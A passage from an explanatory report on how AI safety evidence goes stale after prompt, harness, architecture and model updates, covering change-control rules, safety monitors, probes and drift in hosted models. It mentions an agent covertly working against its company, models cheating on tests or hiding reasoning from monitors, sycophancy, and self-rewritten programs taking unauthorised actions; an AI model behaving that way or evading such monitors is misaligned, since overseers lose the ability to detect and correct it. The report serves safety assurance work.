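Small patches can also add up. Twenty one-sentence edits could replace most of a prompt, even if the shop logged each one as "no effect". To guard against this, the shop could compare each edited prompt with the last one it tested rather than with last week's. Lonkar uses a fixed older version for protected measures for a similar reason.

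Another gap in E1 is that it treats an incomplete list of dependencies more leniently than an empty one. A record that lists no dependencies requires a retest after any sizeable change, but a record that lists the prompt and omits the model stays valid when the model changes.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) has a stricter rule, which lets a team reuse evidence after a change only if the evidence's dependencies are unchanged and the assessment covers all of them. It classes evidence as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. A new compiler, for example, may void the tests of a compiled program without affecting the approval of its requirements. The design also calls for an inventory of each agent run, including the model and its provider, the tools, the document sources and the evaluation settings. A team needs a record like this to notice that a component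 has changed, but someone still has to judge whether it is complete.

### Fixed periods and decaying confidence

A simpler rule is to remove the system's powers after any change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. The central claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

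The claim applies to a stated configuration of the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code changes but can't merge them into the product until the updated version passes revalidation. Barrett and colleagues wrote this rule to answer the objection that showing the controls are adequate on the first day doesn't show they are adequate for a more capable version that arrives a month later. RobotCorp therefore keeps the claim current throughout the three months instead of assuming that nothing will change.

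Under Srivastava's rules, by contrast, an updated system whose evidence needs a retest may keep running until the deadline, unless its approver steps in. RobotCorp's rule is safer during that time, and it avoids arguments about whether a change is minor. But its three-part configuration leaves out the codebase, which changes every day and affects what the agent does.

The rule stops an unvalidated version from adding code, but does nothing about code already inside robots on customers' premises. For that code, Barrett and colleagues rely on the robots' physical limits, and on an audit of shipped products if RobotCorp catches the agent covertly working against it. The case is also unfinished, because RobotCorp would still have to build the controls and gather the evidence for them, and nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure.

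Three months is a conventional period. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that the interval should depend on how fast the evidence goes stale. They express confidence in a decision as a number between 0 and 1, which falls as the evidence ages. When it drops below a threshold τ, the system needs re-certification. The organisation fixes τ beforehand and sets it higher for more serious decisions. As an illustration, they write

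C(t) = C₀ e^(−λt)

where C₀ is the confidence on the day of the test, t is the time since then and λ is the rate of decay. Confidence reaches the threshold at t = ln(C₀/τ)/λ. If the shop starts at 0.95 with a threshold of 0.80, and λ is 0.01 a week, the evidence lasts 17 weeks. At a rate of 0.05 a week it lasts 3.4 weeks. Raising the threshold to 0.90 at the slower rate reduces the 17 weeks to 5.4.

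Srivastava and Sah say that they did not derive this curve from data and that real evidence often loses value in jumps. A new model can cause such a jump, so a smooth curve can help with the calendar clock but can't replace the change clock. They present the confidence score as a concept and don't settle on a way to measure it. A team can estimate λ only by repeating its tests over time, which it can't have done for an assistant it released last week, so the shop has to start with a conventional interval and shorten it if the first repeat gives a different result.

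### Rules for aviation tools and medical devices

Aviation has long had a version of the change clock. An aircraft software team may use a tool to do some of its checking, such as testing whether code follows a coding standard. The team must first qualify the tool under the DO-330 standard by showing that it is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that a qualification holds only within one user's context. The tool's developer tests it, and the user tests it again in the environment where it will run. This division makes it easier to renew the qualification when the user upgrades its workstations.

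Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises when a team may reuse an earlier qualification:

- **Nothing has changed.** The qualification carries over if the tool version, its requirements, its documentation, its required level of assurance and its environment are all the same.
- **Only the environment has changed.** The qualification carries over if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
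- **The tool has changed.** The applicant must qualify it again, but can use an impact analysis to limit the work to the affected parts.

The applicant carries the burden of proof, so a qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. A change of any size, even one line, requires requalification if it affects what the tool's output proves.

*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) explores this kind of reuse alongside a case study of test equipment that a company built for itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* has a similar rule for software processes. A company that wants to keep the processes from an earlier certified project needs an analysis to support its claim that they have not changed significantly.

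The burden of proof would be easy to adopt for AI, since the shop could treat a result as void after any change until somebody writes down why it still holds. The division of work between developer and user also suits AI, because the shop can test a model in its own setting but can't repeat the developer's tests for severe misuse.

The impact analysis is much harder to transfer. Airborne software engineers can trace code to a requirement and a test, so they can work out which tests a changed line affects. Nobody can trace a model's weights this way. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". If a developer trains a model to be more polite, it may also become more generous with refunds, and no document would show the connection.

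Zietsman responds by applying the aviation rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its system prompt, because their text stays fixed even when the model's answers vary. Each document would list the events that void it, how soon somebody must check it even if none of those events occurs, and who is responsible. Anyone editing the prompt would then see both expiry conditions. But an up-to-date prompt is weak evidence about how a new model will follow it, so the shop would still have to test the assistant.

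Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make each change in the plan without a new application, but must still validate it.

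The FDA's guidance explains when a modification still needs a new application and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is final, but the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties. The agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft, according to Mirto and colleagues.

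The shop could write a plan like this for its own edits. The plan might specify test cases and margins for each edit that rewords an answer about delivery, and let staff release any edit that passes. An edit that affected refunds would still go to the head of customer service.

This works less well for the general-purpose model underneath. A medical device has a stated purpose, so the manufacturer and the regulator can agree on which measures must not get worse, whereas some people use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer has never heard of. The developer also can't describe its next model closely enough to assess the impact beforehand. It could perhaps write a plan for a narrower change, such as new serving software that should leave the answers unchanged.

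Developers could at least help their customers tell when a result has lapsed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish capability results for an identified configuration, along with the assumptions behind their safety claims. If the shop's supplier moved to a new version, the shop could see which of the developer's results no longer applied. Manufacturers of components for other safety-critical industries already provide this kind of information, but Barrett and colleagues say that developers of the most advanced models do not.

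### Retesting everything or only what changed

After a change, the team can repeat every test or only the tests the change might affect. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) favours selective retesting, because starting again discards accepted work and repeats checks the change could not have affected. But it warns that stale evidence can look current if nobody has declared what it depends on. It also finds too little evidence to recommend one mechanism for every kind of work.

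For the shop, the main drawback of full retesting is delay. Its canary runs for a month, so repeating the whole process after every change would limit the shop to twelve changes a year. Correcting a wrong delivery time in the prompt would take as long as replacing the model.

Showing that a failure is rare can take thousands of trials in which it never occurs, so tests for some of the most serious harms are among the most expensive to repeat. A team that wants to save money will be most tempted to skip these tests.

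Selective retesting is safe only if the list of dependencies is right. Suppose the shop has 40 evidence records, and the register still lists all 40 as valid after a change. If each of those decisions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one record has lapsed unnoticed. The 1% is invented, and Srivastava reports no measurements of how often such lists are wrong. The risk is probably much higher for a new model than for a change to ordinary code, because nobody can trace which behaviours the new weights affect.

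The kind of change is therefore a better guide to what needs retesting than its size. If the shop alters the refund limit on its server, its engineers can trace what the change affects and retest only that. If the model changes, the shop should repeat every test, including those whose results would still be valid according to the register. Even the drill that times how fast staff detect a failure could give a different result if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

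It is harder to tell whether a prompt edit invalidates earlier evidence, because engineers can read every word that changed but can't trace the effects on the assistant's behaviour. The shop could run a short, fixed set of tests after each edit and the full set at the review-by date. The full set would also give it a chance to catch the combined effects of patches made since the last full run.

The shop can test its dependency list too. After each change, it could rerun five records chosen at random from the 40 that the register still lists as valid. If one of the 40 is no longer valid, and rerunning it would reveal the problem, one set of five has a one in eight chance of including it, and ten sets have about a 74% chance. If a rerun fails, the list is unreliable and the shop should retest all 40. Srivastava sets aside part of the monitoring budget for random audits, but doesn't include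 them in the rules for the register.

Full retesting is easier to accept if the changed system can do some of its work in the meantime. RobotCorp's agent can propose code while it waits for revalidation. The shop could let a new version of its assistant answer questions while staff handle all refunds. This would limit the financial damage, but the new version could still wrongly tell a customer that she can't return her sofa, leading her to throw away the packaging.

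## Why an architecture change can void earlier results

To use a test result in a release decision, a developer has to assume things the test didn't show, such as that the testers got the model's best performance. If one of those assumptions is false for a later system, the old result no longer supports a release, even though the record of it hasn't changed.

Architecture changes are especially likely to cause this, because the assumptions are often about how the model computes or how the system around it works. The argument has four steps:

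1. A test result supports a claim about safety only together with certain assumptions about the system.
2. The result carries over to a changed system only if that system still meets the assumptions.
3. An architecture change can break an assumption without causing an error message or lowering any score the team watches.
4. The team therefore can't rely on the old result until it has checked the assumptions on the new system or repeated the test.

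This doesn't mean that the new system is dangerous. It may be safer than the old one, but the old result can't establish that.

Four assumptions are particularly exposed to architecture changes:

- The test setup draws out the model's full ability.
- Safeguards tuned on the old system's outputs still recognise the new system's outputs.
- Monitors can still read the model's reasoning.
- Probes inside the model still measure the same thing.

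Under Srivastava's proposed table for invalidating evidence, someone has to decide whether a change is major, and checking these assumptions is one way to do so.

### Programs that passed under the old rules

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the third step, which may seem unlikely because a team might expect a thoroughly tested system to give some warning before it fails. The researchers changed the rules a system worked under but left the language model alone.

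In the experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs to make them cheaper to run. Each program had to check that a user had permission before it acted. Some programs saved money by remembering the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, changed. These programs passed every test.

After four rounds of rewriting, Zhang and colleagues introduced a rule that none of the tests had covered. In one variant, a user's permission could depend on another person's. If that person lost access, the user lost it too, but the user's token kept its version number. A program that relied on the version number would keep acting for someone who no longer had permission.

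The experiment had 72 histories, covering three editing models, two variants of the new rule and 12 random starts for each combination. When the rule changed, 22 of the 72 programs in use took unauthorised actions, 21 made other mistakes, such as failing to complete permitted work, and 29 were fully correct. All 22 unsafe programs came from the 24 histories in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the program. All 72 original programs, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

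Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which program to run from an archive of earlier versions. Six rounds after the change, the results were:

| How the system chose a program to run | Unsafe | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| By its recorded scores under the old rules | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| By testing it again under the new rules | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

Revalidation took 23.1% more test runs, or about 541 per history instead of 439. It helped only when it covered the program in use. When the system retested the program it was about to edit but still used the old scores to choose which program to run, all 22 unsafe programs stayed in use.

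A repair was usually available. In 123 of the 132 rounds in which old scores led to an unsafe program being selected, the editing model had just produced a version that passed the new tests. Systems that kept no archive, and only retested and edited the current program, also fixed the problem quickly. The lasting harm therefore came from trusting old scores rather than from any difficulty in making the repair.

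The experiment used small programs in a simulated environment, and the researchers knew exactly when the rules had changed, which a company might not. But it does show why running more of the old tests wouldn't have helped. Under the old rules, an unchanged version number did mean unchanged permission, so the shortcut would have kept passing. The team needed different tests, and could only know that by checking what assumptions the old ones relied on.

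### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test setup prevented the model from showing it. The setup, or harness, is the software that gives the model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Adding persistent memory to a product can therefore make an old low score misleading.

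Two scores from September 2026 show how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system has to work out unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another:

| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
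| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The harness also affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

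OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* describes two changes to the harness. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, so it didn't have to work out the game again every turn. The other compacted long conversations, whereas the standard harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's two figures for Astra show a similar effect.

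These results show how a passing score can stop being valid evidence, although they come from games and don't show how much memory would raise a score on a test of hacking skill. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a hacking test. A model without persistent memory scores 63%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Six months later, the developer adds memory to the product. The weights are the same and the 63% is still on file, but nobody knows what the product would score now.

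A changed harness can also invalidate a comparison between two models. TNW notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. A release team could make the same mistake by upgrading its harness and then comparing a new candidate's score with the current model's stored score.

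Adding memory can create new failures as well as new abilities. Mirto and colleagues observe that agents often fail because of how their planning, memory, tools and users interact, and that tests of the separate parts can miss these failures. If the furniture shop's assistant starts to remember customers, it could reveal one household member's order to another. The shop's old privacy tests couldn't have found this problem, because each test conversation started with an empty memory.

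### Recognising the new system's outputs

Some safeguards are separate filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Others are behaviors trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime. Both can depend on details of the model that a redesign would change.

One such detail is expert routing. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained a small model of this kind to refuse harmful requests. Against three types of attack, 99–100% of its answers were harmless. When they ran the trained model on the same requests with its routing choices from before the safety training, the figure fell to 54–61%.

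Before any safety training, the figure had been 10–47%, depending on the attack, so the training had improved some of the experts. But much of the gain came from the router avoiding the unsafe ones. If a developer later replaced the routing scheme to make the model faster, the model could lose much of that protection even if its experts stayed the same. This is an inference, since Liang and colleagues didn't test a new routing scheme. They also found that the loss can be avoided by training the unsafe experts directly, after which 94–96% of answers remained harmless with the original routing.

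The safest leading models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) all use a mixture-of-experts architecture, but the paper concludes that the architecture's effect on safety is still unclear. A developer that switches to it therefore has to test the resulting model's safety.

For separate filters, the closest evidence comes from classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that such a classifier can fail when the embeddings shift, while still assigning high confidence to its answers. It recommends retraining these classifiers whenever the model changes. However, the experiment used artificial shifts, and many filters read ordinary text rather than embeddings.

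A text filter should be easier to carry over, because a new model still writes in the same language. But it can miss an output in an unfamiliar form. Suppose the shop tuned a filter on sentences from version 14 to stop the assistant from revealing addresses. If a new version replies with a link to a map, the filter may let the address through. None of these experiments measured how often text filters fail this way after a redesign.

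### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can have another model check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Some newer designs replace the written steps with latent reasoning, in which the model passes lists of numbers back to itself. This takes less computing, but the monitoring model can then read only the final answer.

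In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared four versions of the same one-billion-parameter model. One wrote out its reasoning, two used latent reasoning and one answered directly. The researchers gave them school maths problems and common-sense questions, some with a hint, such as a user suggesting an answer. A monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer.

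In maths, the written reasoning often exposed the hint's influence because the model calculated one number and then gave another. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases. Reading the reasoning gave little advantage on the common-sense questions, where a model can find a plausible argument for several answers. The answer and the reasoning were mismatched in only 26% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 7% of other cases.

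The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activity as it produced the answer. It also worked for latent reasoning, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model mattered more than whether the reasoning was latent.

This is good news for developers who plan to build a new monitor, but it doesn't show that an old one still works, because the researchers trained new probes for each model. Some of these probes also worked poorly on new questions. The researchers scored them with the measure that Zeloni and colleagues used for graders, where 50% is guessing. On a second set of common-sense questions, the probe's score fell by five points to 76% for the model with written reasoning. For the two latent models, it fell by 17 points to 74% and by 25 points to 53%. On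 a second set of maths problems, the latent models' probes lost only three to five points.

The models were small, and the researchers had trained them to rely on the hints. A larger model with a reason to hide something might behave differently.

Customers can also lack access to the model's internals. The furniture shop rents its model through a supplier, so it can't install a probe. If the supplier moved to latent reasoning, the shop would lose the monitor it had tested and couldn't build the replacement that worked best in this study.

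Reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even if it remains visible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training a model to keep its reasoning short can remove information that a monitor needs, because the model can still reach the right answer without it. Further training substantially restored what the monitor had lost. A developer could therefore repair the damage, but might not notice it, because the model's scores on ordinary tasks might not fall.

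### Measuring the same thing inside the model

A probe is usually a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers in one layer of a model, such as a score for how harmful a prompt seems. The probe depends on those numbers keeping the same meaning.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of model update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model ought to refuse. The table uses the same ranking measure and shows how often a probe's score fell by at least five points, and how often it ended below 70%, which Duan considered unusable.

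| Update | Fell by at least 5 points | Ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, by three families of method | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning on top of a compressed model | 54% | 13.75% |

Compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, hardly affected the probes. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, often damaged them. Combining the two did the most damage, although Duan tested the combination with only one of the three training sets used for ordinary fine-tuning. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that two changes are safe together just because one was harmless alone.

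The type of probe also mattered. Across all the updates, 57% of the results for probes of private information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes of requests the model should refuse. A team that checked only the refusal probes could wrongly conclude that all its probes still worked.

Duan's measure shows whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. A safeguard also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. If an update adds ten points to every prompt's score, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now cross the threshold.

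Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes across public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed when the model changed. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In a second group of nine, it doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The groups used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so the reason for the contrast isn't clear. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ranking measure moved by less than 0.6 points in every comparison.

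If a safeguard like this checked the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations, and nearly all were harmless, staff there would go from reviewing about 400 false alarms a month to about 6,000. They might well turn the safeguard off. A fall in the alarm rate would be harder to notice, because it would look like a month with little to flag.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an update can change the scale on which a robot's software expresses its actions. A safety limit written in the old scale then has to be checked again, even if nobody has edited it.

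A complete redesign could cause a more obvious failure. A probe has one weight for each number in the layer it reads, so it won't run on a model whose layers have a different width. The team would know at once that it needed a new probe. A new model with layers of the same width is more dangerous, because the old probe will still run and produce scores that look normal.

### How much of this applies to a true redesign

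There is little direct evidence on architecture changes, and most of these experiments changed something smaller. Duan deliberately kept the architecture the same. Some of the updates that Shire and Kim tested lengthened the text a model could handle or removed a limit on how far back its attention reached, but none changed the number of layers or their width. Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. The Astra comparison changed the surrounding system, but measured skill at games. Ferreira and colleagues came closest to a true redesign by changing how a model reasons, but their model was tiny by current standards.

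Applying these findings to a full redesign therefore requires an inference. If fine-tuning can break a probe while every layer stays in place, replacing the layers seems at least as likely to break it. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. Larger changes to the weights also don't always do more damage, since compression alters weights throughout a model and Duan's probes mostly kept working after it.

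The evidence for retesting after fine-tuning is stronger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, removed a model's safety training. Those were deliberate attempts to remove it, so ordinary fine-tuning may do much less harm.

### Testing whether two systems are similar enough

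Some earlier results can remain valid after some design changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, allows a few targeted tests after a small change but suggests that changes to core behaviour may need a new evaluation.

Duan's results partly support this. None of the 840 probe tests after compression ended below the usable level. Duan could also partly predict which probes an update would damage, so a team could check those first. Many of the damaged probes were easy to repair. In a separate set of tests, 111 probes needed repair, and Duan fixed all of them by mapping the new model's internal numbers back to the old model's, without labelling any new examples.

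*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes designed to work across models. They measure how close a prompt is to a fixed set of reference prompts instead of using its raw activations. With 315 reference prompts, every model produces 315 distances, however wide its layers are, so the same probe could in principle read two quite different models.

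Similar systems can sometimes share evidence, but the developer has to show that they are similar in the ways that matter. A bridging test runs a limited set of checks on both the old and the new system to find out whether an earlier result still applies. Barrett and colleagues suggest that simplifications in a safety argument must be "true enough" for the decision in hand. The claim that two models are equivalent is one of these simplifications, and a difference between them that is harmless when answering delivery questions may be unacceptable when issuing refunds.

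**The test must measure what the decision depends on.** Shire and Kim compared two ways to detect when an update had disrupted a probe's false-alarm rate. A check based on ranking detected only 1.9% of the affected cases. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the unaffected cases. They also tried repairs like Duan's. One version preserved the ranking but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they examined. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts worked much better.

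Their successful check is easy to run because it uses only harmless prompts, but that also means it can't measure how many attacks the probe now misses. A bridging test for a safeguard has to include harmful examples too.

**The team should test the new system twice, once in the old harness for comparison and once in the best setup the team can build.** Using the same harness for both systems makes the comparison fair, but it may not show everything the new system can do. The standard harness treated every model alike and still failed to reveal much of what Astra could do. If the new system's score in the best setup crosses a danger threshold, it doesn't matter that the two systems scored similarly in the old harness.

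**The team must set the acceptable difference in advance.** A small test will often find no significant difference between two systems because it is small. A bridging test therefore needs a non-inferiority margin, measured against the last fully tested system.

**The test cases must target the change.** Zhang and colleagues chose programs by testing them under the new rules, but two of the 72 still took unauthorised actions when they faced new combinations of events. To test an assistant with new memory, the shop would need cases with conversations weeks apart, customers who share a computer, and people who ask the assistant to forget something. A random sample of old test questions would not include these cases.

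Bridging tests are least useful for rare failures. Suppose the old system completed 2,995 trials without a failure, the number needed to bound its failure rate below 0.1%. The team then runs both systems on 299 shared cases, and neither fails. This shows only that cases where the new system fails and the old one succeeds make up less than 1% of the total. Adding the old system's possible 0.1% gives an upper limit of 1.1% for the new system's failure rate. But the new system's 299 trials without a failure already put that rate below 1%, so the old result doesn't lower the limit.

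The team can learn more if the test produces a score as well as a pass or fail. A filter that still scores harmful answers far above its threshold is more reassuring than one that barely catches them. But interpreting that margin depends on knowing how the scores are distributed. Shire and Kim used the average and spread of the scores to calculate how the false alarm rate would change, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. In the 22 cases where the rate had actually changed, they came that close in only 77.3%.

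The other option is to show that the claim doesn't depend on the part that changed. For the server's refund limit, the shop can test whether the new model has no other route to the money and whether the server handles any new form of request. If both are true, the shop can keep most of its evidence about the server.

Some earlier results can't be carried over by comparing the old and new models, because the new model lacks what those results measured. If the shop's supplier compressed its model, the shop could run both versions side by side and might reasonably keep many of its records. But if the supplier moved the model's reasoning out of visible text, the shop would have no reasoning to give its monitor. It would have to drop the monitor from its safety case and find out whether the remaining safeguards were good enough.

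## How quickly results about deployed models go out of date

The furniture shop can freeze its prompt and document store, but only the supplier can freeze the model the shop rents. Several researchers have looked for changes in hosted models by giving them the same test on different dates. Unlike the researchers who ran the controlled experiments on architecture changes, they usually don't know what changed between the dates, or whether anything did.

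The method goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the two versions were openly different, so the drop does not prove that a model can change behind a fixed name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that this study and several later ones did not state how small a change their tests could detect.

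### A bias audit repeated after a year

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run tested 216 profiles, 25 times apiece. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026, for a total of sixteen runs over thirteen months. The models came from five providers.

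Only one of the models Facchini tested in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route by September 2026. Google and Mistral had shut down theirs, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Facchini therefore tested the successors as well, and added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

In all sixteen runs, the models invested more in founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in founders from less prestigious universities. Facchini also tried six different pitches in October, and the preference held up in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But the size of the preference varied:

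| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Average extra investment | Model in September 2026 | Average extra investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

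Among the successors, only DeepSeek's difference remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. From DeepSeek's old model to its new one, the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in how much it gave the founders it funded fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. A firm that monitored only investment size would have thought the bias had shrunk.

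GPT-4.1 is the most important case for release gates, because Facchini requested the same dated version both times, with identical prompts. In 2025 it invested more in founders with French names than in founders with white American names, and a year later the gap had disappeared. As a group, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. A third run five weeks later gave similar results to the second, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. However, Facchini formed the hypothesis after collecting the first two rounds of data, and the 2025 responses include no record of which model answered.

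Claude Fable 5.1 may have changed much faster. The extra amount it invested in elite founders rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000 in five weeks, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini can't tell whether this was a lasting change or noise.

A gate compares a number with a threshold, so it relies on the size of the effect, which is the part of these results that didn't last. An auditor's finding in 2025 that the models favoured elite universities would still have been right a year later, but a pass based on the size of that effect might no longer have been valid.

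### Changes over hours, weeks and months

Chauvin and his co-authors tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests to a particular model, over more than four months of 2025. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities always vary a little, so the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these involved models whose weights anyone can download, where customers might expect more stability. They found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

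If changes arrive at random at that average rate, there is about a 19% chance of at least one during the 90 days for which the shop accepts its test results. At Fireworks, the host with the highest rate, the chance is about 42%. But some changes may not matter to customers. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into pieces.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used prompts that made a model almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model could alter the reply. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, which Together AI's public changelog confirms, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model.

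Some models stay the same for months, although their scores may still vary. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no lasting trend, and the 2025 endpoint study detected no change in the same version between June and December. But the scores rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns, which explained about 20% of the variation and covered a range of 14 points out of 100. Busy servers could be the cause, though the researchers couldn't observe the servers. The study used only one problem, but its results suggest that tests on Monday morning and Saturday night could give different scores even if nothing permanent had changed.

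Other studies found much larger differences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for models that were both named GPT-5. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy, as positive behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original results rather than the researchers' own run, so differences in setup may have contributed. But GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both sets, so setup differences are less likely to explain the whole reversal.

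A team that stores only total scores can also miss changes in individual answers when the total stays the same. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 maths tasks correctly, and did so again seven weeks later, after an update from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. The second time, it got three of the earlier successes wrong and three of the earlier failures right, though with so few tasks, some of this may be chance.

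In daily tests, it can be hard to tell a real decline from ordinary variation. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) runs just over 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day, for less than $50 each time. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores varied enough to change the rankings, and the top three models often swapped places. An earlier nine-day trial suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, possibly because of changes OpenAI reported on 29 July. Nine days is too short to be sure, given how much scores normally vary.

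### How old published results are

A team choosing a model may rely on other people's tests, which can be out of date before anyone reads them. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. Iacono searched for studies with help from an AI model and chose ones that covered a wide range of subjects and publication types, so they aren't a representative sample.

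Across 40 studies, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. In 35 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only seven studies identified a model precisely enough to show which version they had tested, and three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

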